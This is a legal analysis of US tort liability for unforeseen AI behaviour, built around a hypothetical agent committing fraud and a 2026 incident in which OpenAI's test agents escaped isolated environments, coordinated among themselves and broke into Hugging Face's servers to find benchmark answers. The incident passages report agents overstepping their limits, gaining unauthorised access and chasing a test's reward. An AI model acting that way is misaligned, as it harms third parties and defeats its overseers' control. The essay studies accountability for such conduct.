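# Product Liability, Agency Law and Strict Liability for Harm from Unforeseen AI Behaviour

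## Four legal routes from an AI system's act to a company's liability

An AI system can injure someone, or cost them money, by doing something that nobody told it to do. The victim will usually seek compensation under tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages. Trespass, defamation, fraud and running over a pedestrian through careless driving are all torts. The victim, rather than the state, brings the case and needs no contract with the defendant. Judges made most American tort law, and it varies from state to state. To find the prevailing rule, lawyers often consult the Restatements, which are summaries of case law written and periodically revised by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors.

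Software cannot be a defendant. Justia's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* explains that if a self-driving car hits another vehicle, the victim cannot hold the AI liable for "negligence" as she could a human driver. She has to bring her claim against a person or a company. That could be the developer who trained the model, the deployer who used it in a service, or the user who gave it the task, and one company may fill two of these roles. In 2025 California enacted a statute that bars defendants from pleading the AI's autonomy as a defence, but a claimant there still has to show why a particular defendant should pay for the harm. The four main ways to do that are negligence, product liability, vicarious liability, and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

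### Two meanings of "agent"

Engineers and lawyers use the word "agent" to mean different things. For engineers, an agent is a kind of program. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act by itself to reach goals that a user sets. A program that takes the instruction "book me a week in Lisbon", compares flights and pays for one fits this definition, while a chatbot that only answers questions hardly does.

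In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A shop assistant who sells you a coat, for example, is the shop's legal agent. Both sides must have agreed to the arrangement, and Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that current AI agents cannot agree to it. Someone who sends an AI agent shopping therefore does not become a principal merely because the product is called an "agent".

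### Emergent behaviour, and what "unforeseen" can mean

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares it to a vending machine that dispenses a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. But when developers build a spam filter with machine learning, they supply examples of spam and ordinary mail, and training produces sorting rules that no programmer wrote. The models inside today's AI agents are made by a similar process on a vastly larger scale. Emergent behaviour is conduct of an AI system that its makers did not program, instruct or specifically predict.

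Ramakrishnan's 2026 law-review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a hypothetical that shows the legal difficulty. A user tells an AI agent to buy party supplies online. While carrying out the task, the agent starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds her. We can add to the example that one company trained the model, another runs the shopping service, and the stranger loses $5,000.

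Was the fraud unforeseen? Arguments about AI liability often slide between three answers.

- **Nobody ordered it.** This is true of the party fraud and of all emergent behaviour. It tells a court very little. Nobody orders a brake failure either, and carmakers pay for those.
- **The details were a surprise.** The developer could not have said which AI agent would cheat which person, on what day or with what story, but could have said that some of them might cheat somebody.
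- **Nobody could have foreseen an act of that kind.** Examples are hard to give, since anyone who can describe the act in advance has, to that extent, foreseen it.

Courts generally require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its exact course, so a developer who was surprised only by the details has little defence on that ground. Much then depends on how broadly the court describes the kind of harm. The same event could be described as an AI agent "deceiving people", which is foreseeable, or "defrauding a bystander while shopping for balloons", which sounds much less so. Ramakrishnan considers the risk of fraud readily foreseeable because researchers have already observed highly deceptive behaviour in tests of leading models. Claimants will argue for the broad description and defendants for the narrow one, and judges have no formula for choosing between them.

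Why the system acted as it did is a separate question. Weil and colleagues distinguish capability failures, where the system is not good enough for the job; misalignment, where it can do the job but has goals that conflict with the user's; and misuse, where it does harm because a user told it to. The party fraud looks like misalignment, but a capability failure can be just as unexpected.

Foreseeability matters on every route. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, treats it as central to tort law and as a requirement for claims in negligence, product liability and strict liability. Its role differs across these three types of claim.

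### Negligence

Negligence is the default route. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts award damages.

Foreseeability comes in first through the duty. A company owes reasonable care, according to an article in Lawfare, to "everyone foreseeably put at risk by its activities", whether or not they are customers. It comes in again when the court judges how careful the company was. One yardstick is the Learned Hand test, which takes its name from an American judge. As Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, describes it, leaving out a precaution is negligent only if the precaution would have cost less than the harm one could expect without it. With B for the cost of the precaution, P for the probability of the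 harm and L for its size, the omission is negligent when

B < P × L.

Suppose another round of testing would cost a developer $50,000 and remove a 1 in 100 chance of injuries worth $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the tests is careless. But the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L) must be figures that a sensible developer could have estimated beforehand. The calculation therefore excludes any kind of danger that nobody could have foreseen, however severe.

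Causation can also be a serious obstacle. The claimant must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just the model, caused the harm. If the developer skipped some tests, for example, the claimant must show that those tests would have caught the problem, or at least kept the model off the market. Herbosch notes that with AI it is often unclear whether a careful developer's system would have done the same thing.

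The stranger in the party case never gets that far, because her loss is what lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to her body or damage to her property. Negligence law imposes a duty to guard against such losses only in narrow circumstances, for instance where the two parties already have a special relationship. In the classic American case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (New York, 1931), a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit report, and the court refused to hold the accountants liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that, under the orthodox rule, the developer of a model that commits fraud is in the same position as those accountants. The stranger therefore loses because of the type of loss she suffered, even if the fraud was entirely foreseeable and the developer tested nothing.

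### Product liability

A product liability claim is about the product and not, at least in theory, about how carefully the company behaved. The claimant must prove that the defendant is in the business of selling or distributing products, that it sold or distributed this one, that the product was defective, and that the defect harmed a person or property. She can sue anyone in the chain of distribution, which for an AI agent could include the developer and the deployer.

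A product can have three kinds of defect. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's own design. One cracked bottle in a batch is an example. The maker is liable for the harm it causes, no matter how good its quality control was. A design defect is a flaw that every copy shares. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to alert users to a danger.

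Herbosch explains that harmful AI outputs mostly count as design defects because they stem from training, not from an error in production. Weil and colleagues reported in November 2024 that no court had yet found a manufacturing defect in software, and they questioned what one would look like, since software copies perfectly. The distinction matters to claimants because courts commonly judge a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Product liability is strict mainly for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. Foreseeability also matters in design cases, because sellers are liable for injuries that result from a product's foreseeable uses.

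A court must first accept that the AI agent is a product. American law has not settled whether software is a product or a service, and a service provider is normally liable only for negligence. Gabison and Xian think that AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Herbosch thinks that today's AI agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume, mainly because the developer, like any manufacturer, is best placed to find and fix the fault. Both may be right about the technology, since they disagree over which resemblance should count.

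Product liability also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan argues that it therefore does not apply when a developer runs a model only inside its own company and the model harms an outsider.

In the party case a company did offer the shopping service to the public, so distribution is probably not the difficulty. Ramakrishnan suggests that product liability may be a more promising way to fill the gap negligence leaves in fraud cases than vicarious liability (the next route below), since a model that defrauds people would appear to fall short of the safety consumers can legitimately expect. That seems right about the defect, but the Restatement's basic rule covers harm to persons or property, and the stranger has lost only money. She would need a court to extend the rule to purely financial loss and to treat the software as a product.

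### Vicarious liability

Under the rule of respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), an employer is liable if the claimant proves that an employee committed a tort within the scope of employment, meaning roughly the work the employee was there to do. This holds even if the employer itself was careful. A delivery firm with exemplary training still pays for the harm its driver causes by running a red light on the delivery round. It generally would not pay for harm caused by an independent contractor, over whose work it has less control.

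Principals can also be liable for carelessly choosing or supervising the people who work for them, which lawyers call negligent hiring or negligent supervision. Gabison and Xian apply both ideas to companies that pick an unsuitable AI agent or fail to watch it. These are negligence claims, so the claimant has to prove what the company itself did wrong.

Weil and colleagues write that respondeat superior "could plausibly be extended" to AI agents that act for their designers or users. The doctrine would need extending because software is not an employee and, since it is not a legal person, cannot commit a tort. A court would therefore have to ask whether the act would have been a tort if a human had done it. That is fairly easy to answer for fraud but much harder for a wrong diagnosis, where someone would have to say what a "careful" model would have concluded.

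Foreseeability matters here because the scope of employment broadly covers the wrongs that an employer could expect to arise from the work. The Restatement excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

The party case tests this limit. If the AI agent lies to a balloon wholesaler to get a lower price, the lie serves the errand, and Ramakrishnan accepts that a court might plausibly hold both the user and the developer liable. The fraud on the stranger, however, has nothing to do with the party, and Ramakrishnan thinks that bringing it within the scope of employment would badly strain the doctrine. The claim against the company behind an AI agent therefore gets weaker the further the agent strays from its instructions, which is a little perverse. Vicarious liability still has one advantage over negligence. Fraud is a tort that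 protects people's money, so if a court did treat the AI agent's fraud as the company's, the rule on pure economic loss would not bar the claim.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities stay dangerous however carefully people carry them on. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Whoever does the blasting pays for the damage, and Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, stresses the main attraction for a victim, which is that she need not prove negligence. She must prove that the defendant carried on the activity, that the activity counts as abnormally dangerous, and that it caused her harm. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay on AI policy, conveys the general idea of strict liability with a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car: the neighbour pays, no matter how good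 the fence was. (The general American rule on straying animals in fact makes an exception for dogs and cats, so a cow would be the safer illustration.)

This route still requires foreseeability, which limits how far the liability extends. Weil and colleagues describe the doctrine as covering "any foreseeable harms" from unusual activities that remain highly risky despite reasonable care. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Supreme Court of Washington refused to apply strict liability. People regard blasting as dangerous because of flying rock and shock waves, and panicking mink are a different kind of risk.

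Henson argues that the doctrine suits AI because AI's own creators admit that they do not know what it can do. Accepting this argument would mean changing how courts use the doctrine. Ramakrishnan opposes that change and considers it fairly aggressive.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would do little for the stranger in any case, because sending software to buy paper plates is not much like blasting. She could argue instead that building the model was the dangerous activity, which is a more serious argument. But its proponents are mainly concerned with catastrophes, and a $5,000 fraud may fall outside the risk that makes building a model dangerous, just as the harm to the mink fell outside the risk of flying rock that makes blasting dangerous.

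### Several rules for one event

A claimant can pursue more than one of these routes at once. In a variant of the party case, the AI agent takes no money from the stranger but talks her into mixing two cleaning products, and the fumes damage her lungs. The ordinary duty of care covers bodily injury, so she can sue the developer for testing the model carelessly. In the same lawsuit, she can plead that the model was a defective product and name the company running the shopping service as another seller in the chain. She might also sue the user, if the user had seen the AI agent misbehave before and let it carry on. Vicarious liability remains doubtful because the conversation had nothing to do with the errand.

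Claims like these normally go to trial together, and Ramakrishnan points out that the jury hears the same evidence for all of them. The outcome of one claim can also affect another. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a carmaker could not have been negligent in designing a car if the design was not defective. A claimant who adds a product claim to her negligence claim may therefore lose both if the jury finds no defect.

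The same rule does not have to govern every AI system. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern some uses of AI or some types of harm, depending on the setting. They say the critical question is whether tort law can manage such variety within what at first looks like one subject.

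That is a proposal. Under existing American law, Ramakrishnan concludes, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Each of the other routes requires a court or legislature to act first, by classifying the model as a product, letting software stand in for an employee, or treating AI development as abnormally dangerous, like blasting.

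## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, so this is a clear case of emergent behaviour. The breach also happened during internal deployment, which Ramakrishnan thinks product liability does not cover. An advocacy group has since sued OpenAI, and two senators have introduced a bill on who should be held responsible for hacking by AI agents.

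### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each task gives an AI agent a piece of software to break into, and the agent succeeds by retrieving a hidden answer, the "flag". OpenAI's summary of its investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models. Some of these may have had no known solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

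Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI's technical report says the company had trained this model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. OpenAI sells the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the copies in the test ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking work, to find out the most they could do.

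The tests ran on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. The AI agents got around the isolation and searched Hugging Face's servers, where they inferred the answers might be stored. In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Under Weil and colleagues' definitions, this is misalignment rather than a capability failure, since the agents were, if anything, too capable. The search was also pointless, because many of the agents already had the flag. They kept going because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would also check how they had found it.

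*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter told the Senate OpenAI had launched about 10,000 AI agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter is president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) gives the same figures for the message board and the attack but puts the number launched at "tens of thousands". On Painter's figures, about one agent in fourteen took part in the attack, which makes it hard to describe the behaviour as a fault in a single copy. However, the agents also influenced one another through the message board,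 so these were not 700 independent failures.

### What the AI agents reached

OpenAI reports that between 10 and 13 July the AI agents ran their own code on 41 of the Hugging Face servers that process datasets. They gained full administrator rights on at least one machine, obtained passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent running on GPT-5.6 copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Others gained write access to Hugging Face's private code. But Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped.

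Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models or datasets, but was still checking whether customer data had been reached. It had closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and called in outside forensic specialists. A damages claim by Hugging Face would consist largely of the cost of work like this.

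Two details might reduce such a claim. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the intruder, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical post-mortem, told the magazine that the AI agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This limits the damage, but the access was still unauthorised.

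OpenAI found that during the incident the models also entered four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, using exposed credentials. They used one account as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two.

### Who knew what, and when

A negligence claim and the lawsuit described below both depend on what people at OpenAI knew before 10 July. The dates come from the two companies' own accounts.

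| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | AI agents in training runs left messages for one another and reached the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed | An internal OpenAI team observed an agent doing this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert during an ExploitGym run | OpenAI's responders traced it to the AI agents; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
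| 4–7 July | AI agents overloaded an internal software service; OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests | Responders found an administrator-level compromise; the leaders in charge did not realise how much the AI agents were communicating |
| 10–13 July | AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder; OpenAI did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the breach and said it had told law enforcement | Hugging Face did not know whose model it was |
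| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected | Neither company had made the connection |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own AI agents | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

The entry for 27 June is probably the most awkward for OpenAI. Its responders had already linked the alert to an evaluation in which AI agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI stresses that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand this. That may not help much in court, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, even if they don't tell their managers.

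### What OpenAI has admitted

OpenAI writes that "this incident should never have occurred" and calls it a "warning shot". A claimant's lawyer would be more interested in several of its more specific statements. The company had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and ran it on many training runs but not on these evaluations. When OpenAI later tried the current version on the records, it concluded that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the AI agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also reran the test with the instructions and controls that surround the public version of ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

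These findings would help a claimant prove causation, because the developer itself has tested what more careful precautions would have done and published the result.

The company was less consistent about the early warnings. Its summary says that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report, published the same day, says that they "could have". Saying "should" comes close to admitting a breach of the duty of care, whereas "could" means only that a better response was possible. In California a claimant can use a company's own statements against it, but she cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the company was careless before it. OpenAI's long list of new safeguards would therefore be less useful to her.

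OpenAI has not admitted legal liability, and parts of its account would support an argument that the harm was unforeseeable. It describes the breach as unprecedented, the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting an attack without authorisation. It had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

The strength of the argument depends on how a court describes the harm. Hardly anyone would have predicted that 700 AI agents would organise themselves and break into another company's systems for the answers to a test. It was much easier to foresee that a model built to be persistent might hack something outside the test when it was being tested for hacking with its safeguards reduced. The technical report lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks that the isolation was meant to prevent, which is fairly good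 evidence that OpenAI foresaw this danger.

### LASST v. OpenAI

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, did not bring the lawsuit. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then, the two companies had begun investigating together.

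Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The case appears to be the first public one seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), not in negligence or product liability. That law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, and a claimant can base an "unlawful" claim on a violation of another statute. LASST relies on the state's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. It could not easily have sued under that act directly, because the act gives the right to sue to the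 computer's owner or lessee, here Hugging Face.

A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law can obtain an injunction or recover money that the defendant took from her, but she cannot obtain damages. She must also have lost money or property herself. LASST says it meets this condition because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. This theory has support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), where the Supreme Court of California held that an organisation can have standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the spending is not simply preparation for the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that a breach at another company did not require LASST, a New York advocacy group, to respond.

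If LASST has standing, the hardest part of its case to prove is probably that someone acted "knowingly". The anti-hacking law punishes people who knowingly access a computer without permission, and the complaint gives two possible answers to who knew. The first is the software. LASST alleges that OpenAI's AI agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and some of the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI published, supports the allegation. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and a few refused to take part because it was unethical. But a court would need a legal theory for treating a program's reasoning as the company's knowledge.

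The second candidate is the staff. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", the latter meaning that they deliberately avoided finding out. It points to OpenAI's decisions to disable the hacking safeguards and to set tasks that the AI agents could not solve as intended. This theory is legally more conventional but harder to support with the facts. In late May and June some staff knew that AI agents were communicating and reaching the internet. This does not show that they knew the agents would break into Hugging Face, and failing to follow up a warning looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness.

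LASST asks the court to bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The first part largely repeats existing law, but if OpenAI disobeyed an injunction, it would be in contempt of court and could be fined without a new lawsuit. However, an order that forbids only "knowing" access may not cover a break-in by an AI agent that nobody expected, which is also a problem for the claim itself. The second part could do more because it targets how OpenAI develops and tests its models. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told Lotz that the aim is to make OpenAI and the rest of the industry change their development processes.

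The complaint lists other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and others on Australian government websites. LASST uses them to argue that further breaches are likely unless the court intervenes. OpenAI responded on 30 September that the breach was serious and that it had taken action, but called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

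### Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code

The complaint also cites section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which stops defendants from blaming the AI. The legislature passed it in 2025 as Assembly Bill 316, and it took effect in January 2026.

The first defines artificial intelligence as any machine-based system, whatever its degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. OpenAI's models easily fit this definition, and so do much simpler systems, such as the spam filter in Herbosch's example.

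The second provides that, when a plaintiff alleges that an AI system harmed her, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers developers, deployers and users, and OpenAI was both developer and user in the Hugging Face breach.

Under the third, the defendant can still raise other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was wholly or partly at fault.

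Section 1714.46 does not create a claim, because it contains no duty, standard of care or rule about who pays. If the party-supplies fraud had happened in California and the stranger sued the developer, the developer could not argue that nobody is liable because the AI agent acted by itself. It could still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, that the user had seen the agent lie before and ignored it, or that the rule on pure economic loss bars the negligence claim. The last argument would probably succeed, and the statute would not change that result.

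Its practical effect depends on a narrow distinction between two defences. A defendant cannot argue that the AI acted on its own, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. When the behaviour is emergent, the same evidence supports both arguments, so a well-advised defendant will plead unforeseeability.

The statute may matter more for the doctrine of superseding cause, under which courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because an independent actor, typically a criminal, intervened between the carelessness and the injury. A developer might have tried to argue that its own AI agent was such an actor. Section 1714.46 seems to rule this out, although its third subdivision protects evidence about causation, which leaves some room for argument.

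This is of limited help to LASST. OpenAI cannot use its written statement that its AI agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed" as a defence. But LASST must prove knowledge as part of its claim, and OpenAI can deny that anyone knew without mentioning autonomy.

### The Senate hearing and the Hawley and Murphy bill

On 30 September 2026, the day after LASST filed its complaint, a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had already opened an investigation into the breach. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify. OpenAI replied that the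 invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the main testimony on liability. According to Liu, Ohm thought that claims might already be available for negligence and product liability under state law, and under federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices. But Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred legislation, including strict liability for the most serious harms. Criminal law was more difficult, because hacking statutes generally require proof of intent and their drafters had human hackers in mind. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, likewise reported that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

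Hawley's own position was simpler, "if you break it, you pay for it", which taken literally is strict liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes a narrower remark from the same day, in which he called AI agents a product whose makers should be responsible if they build it "in a reckless kind of way" and it causes significant harm. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence and much harder to prove than a product defect.

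Several of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more worried about falling behind China. The day before, AI executives had signed a commitment at the White House to develop their technology safely. President Trump called it "morally binding". A claimant could not enforce such a promise directly, but she might cite it as evidence of what the companies consider reasonable.

Roll Call described Hawley's bill as upcoming on the morning of 1 October. Later that day, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of press reports, gives its name as the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and impose criminal and civil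 liability.

Accounts differ on the mental state the bill would require. Before the bill appeared, Roll Call reported that it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. In 葉's later account, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its AI agent was capable of hacking.

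If the second account is right, the test for developers is close to negligence despite the talk of recklessness, because "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms. A developer would also need to foresee only the capability, not a particular attack. That would be easy to prove against a company that runs hacking tests, and the dispute would then be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. This is a low threshold for a criminal offence, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

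The Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was legal when it occurred, so the bill's criminal provisions could apply only to future breaches. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

A separate House proposal is aimed more directly at compensation. On 7 October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had put forward the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Hugging Face was such a third party in the July breach.

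### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can sue in the public interest, so they avoid the argument over standing that LASST faces. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone furthest. Lotz reports that on 28 September, one day before LASST filed its complaint, Uthmeier asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. A complaint his office filed against OpenAI before the breach relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on common law. Like LASST, Florida is using a law about business practices to challenge how a company builds AI.

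According to 葉, the Hawley and Murphy bill would let state attorneys general, as well as the US Attorney General, bring cases under the hacking statute against the developers and operators of AI agents. A state could then act over a breach even if the victim, like Hugging Face, preferred to cooperate with the company responsible.

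## Product claims in American courts: chatbots and driver assistance

Lawsuits over chatbots and driver assistance are a better test of product liability than the Hugging Face breach. The companies offered these systems to the public, and most of the claimants were injured or lost a relative. In the breach, OpenAI had never sold or released the research model that did most of the hacking, and nobody was physically hurt. The two main questions in the lawsuits are whether software counts as a product and what makes its design defective.

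### Two tests for a defective design

Under the older consumer-expectations test, which the Second Restatement adopted in 1965, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) recounts that most cases at the time concerned goods that did not match their designs, such as a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. Nobody expects a bottle to explode, so the test was easy to apply. It became harder to apply when later claimants began to challenge the designs themselves, because consumers often have no clear idea how safe the design of a drug or an engine should be.

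Most courts therefore moved to some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to consider how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product, and what that design would have cost or made worse. California is unusually generous to claimants because once a claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

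The Third Restatement, published in 1998, sets a stricter test for claimants. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided "the foreseeable risks of harm posed by the product", and leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. The claimant must therefore show what the company could have built instead and that the risk was foreseeable. A danger that nobody could have anticipated falls outside this test, as it does the Learned Hand calculation in negligence. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted the alternative-design requirement in full.

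The consumer-expectations test leaves more room for claims about emergent behaviour because it is based on what the consumer expected, not on what the developer could have predicted. If a recipe chatbot recommends a poisonous mushroom, the cook can argue that the chatbot was less safe than she had a right to expect. The developer cannot answer that argument by showing that it did not foresee the recommendation, though under the Third Restatement it might have a defence if its failure to foresee it was reasonable.

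States differ on which test applies. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California let claimants use either one and said a jury could judge the risks of a design with hindsight. The same court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the consumer-expectations test is only for cases where people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform. People probably have such expectations of a chatbot that talks to teenagers, but they may have none about how several hundred AI agents should behave on a shared message board. The leading chatbot ruling and the verdict against Tesla both applied Florida law. Florida's highest court kept the consumer-expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to make claimants prove an alternative design.

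### Why emergent behaviour is rarely a manufacturing defect

Claimants would prefer to plead a manufacturing defect, since reasonable care is no defence to it. But proving a departure from the intended design usually means comparing the item with a sound one from the same production line. All users of a model version get the same weights, the numbers that training produced, so there is no sound copy to compare. There is also no blueprint of the model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan describes training as an automated trial-and-error search in which developers discover a model's weights instead of designing them.

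A claimant could try two ways round this. She could argue that the developer's published rules for the model are its intended design, so an output that breaks them departs from that design. The developer would reply that it built the model exactly as planned and that the rules were an aspiration. She could instead point out that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. On this view, one bad conversation is a little like one cracked bottle. But the randomness is part of the design, and every copy has the same chance of producing the dangerous answer.

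Both arguments are ingenious, but a claimant with a decent design claim has little reason to stake her case on them.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app where people chat with AI-generated characters, some modelled on celebrities or fictional figures. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, where they had worked on language models. Google had supplied the start-up with computing services and later paid for a licence to its model.

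The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before it heard any evidence. At that stage a judge must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) contains no findings about what happened. According to Garcia, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He spent most of his time on it with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told one of the characters that he could "come home" to her right now, and the chatbot urged him to. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

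#### The app and what it said

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, and some precedent supported them. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. For example, families had lost cases that blamed a killing on a video game. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had held that the Lyft app was a product, in a case where a pedestrian alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver who hit him.

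Judge Anne Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content, such as the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, from her complaints about the app itself. The latter were that the app did not check users' ages or let them report problems or filter out indecent material, and that the company had programmed the characters to imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

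She added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The order relies heavily on this reasoning, perhaps too heavily, because almost any complaint about a chatbot's words can be restated as a complaint about the lack of a filter that would have blocked them.

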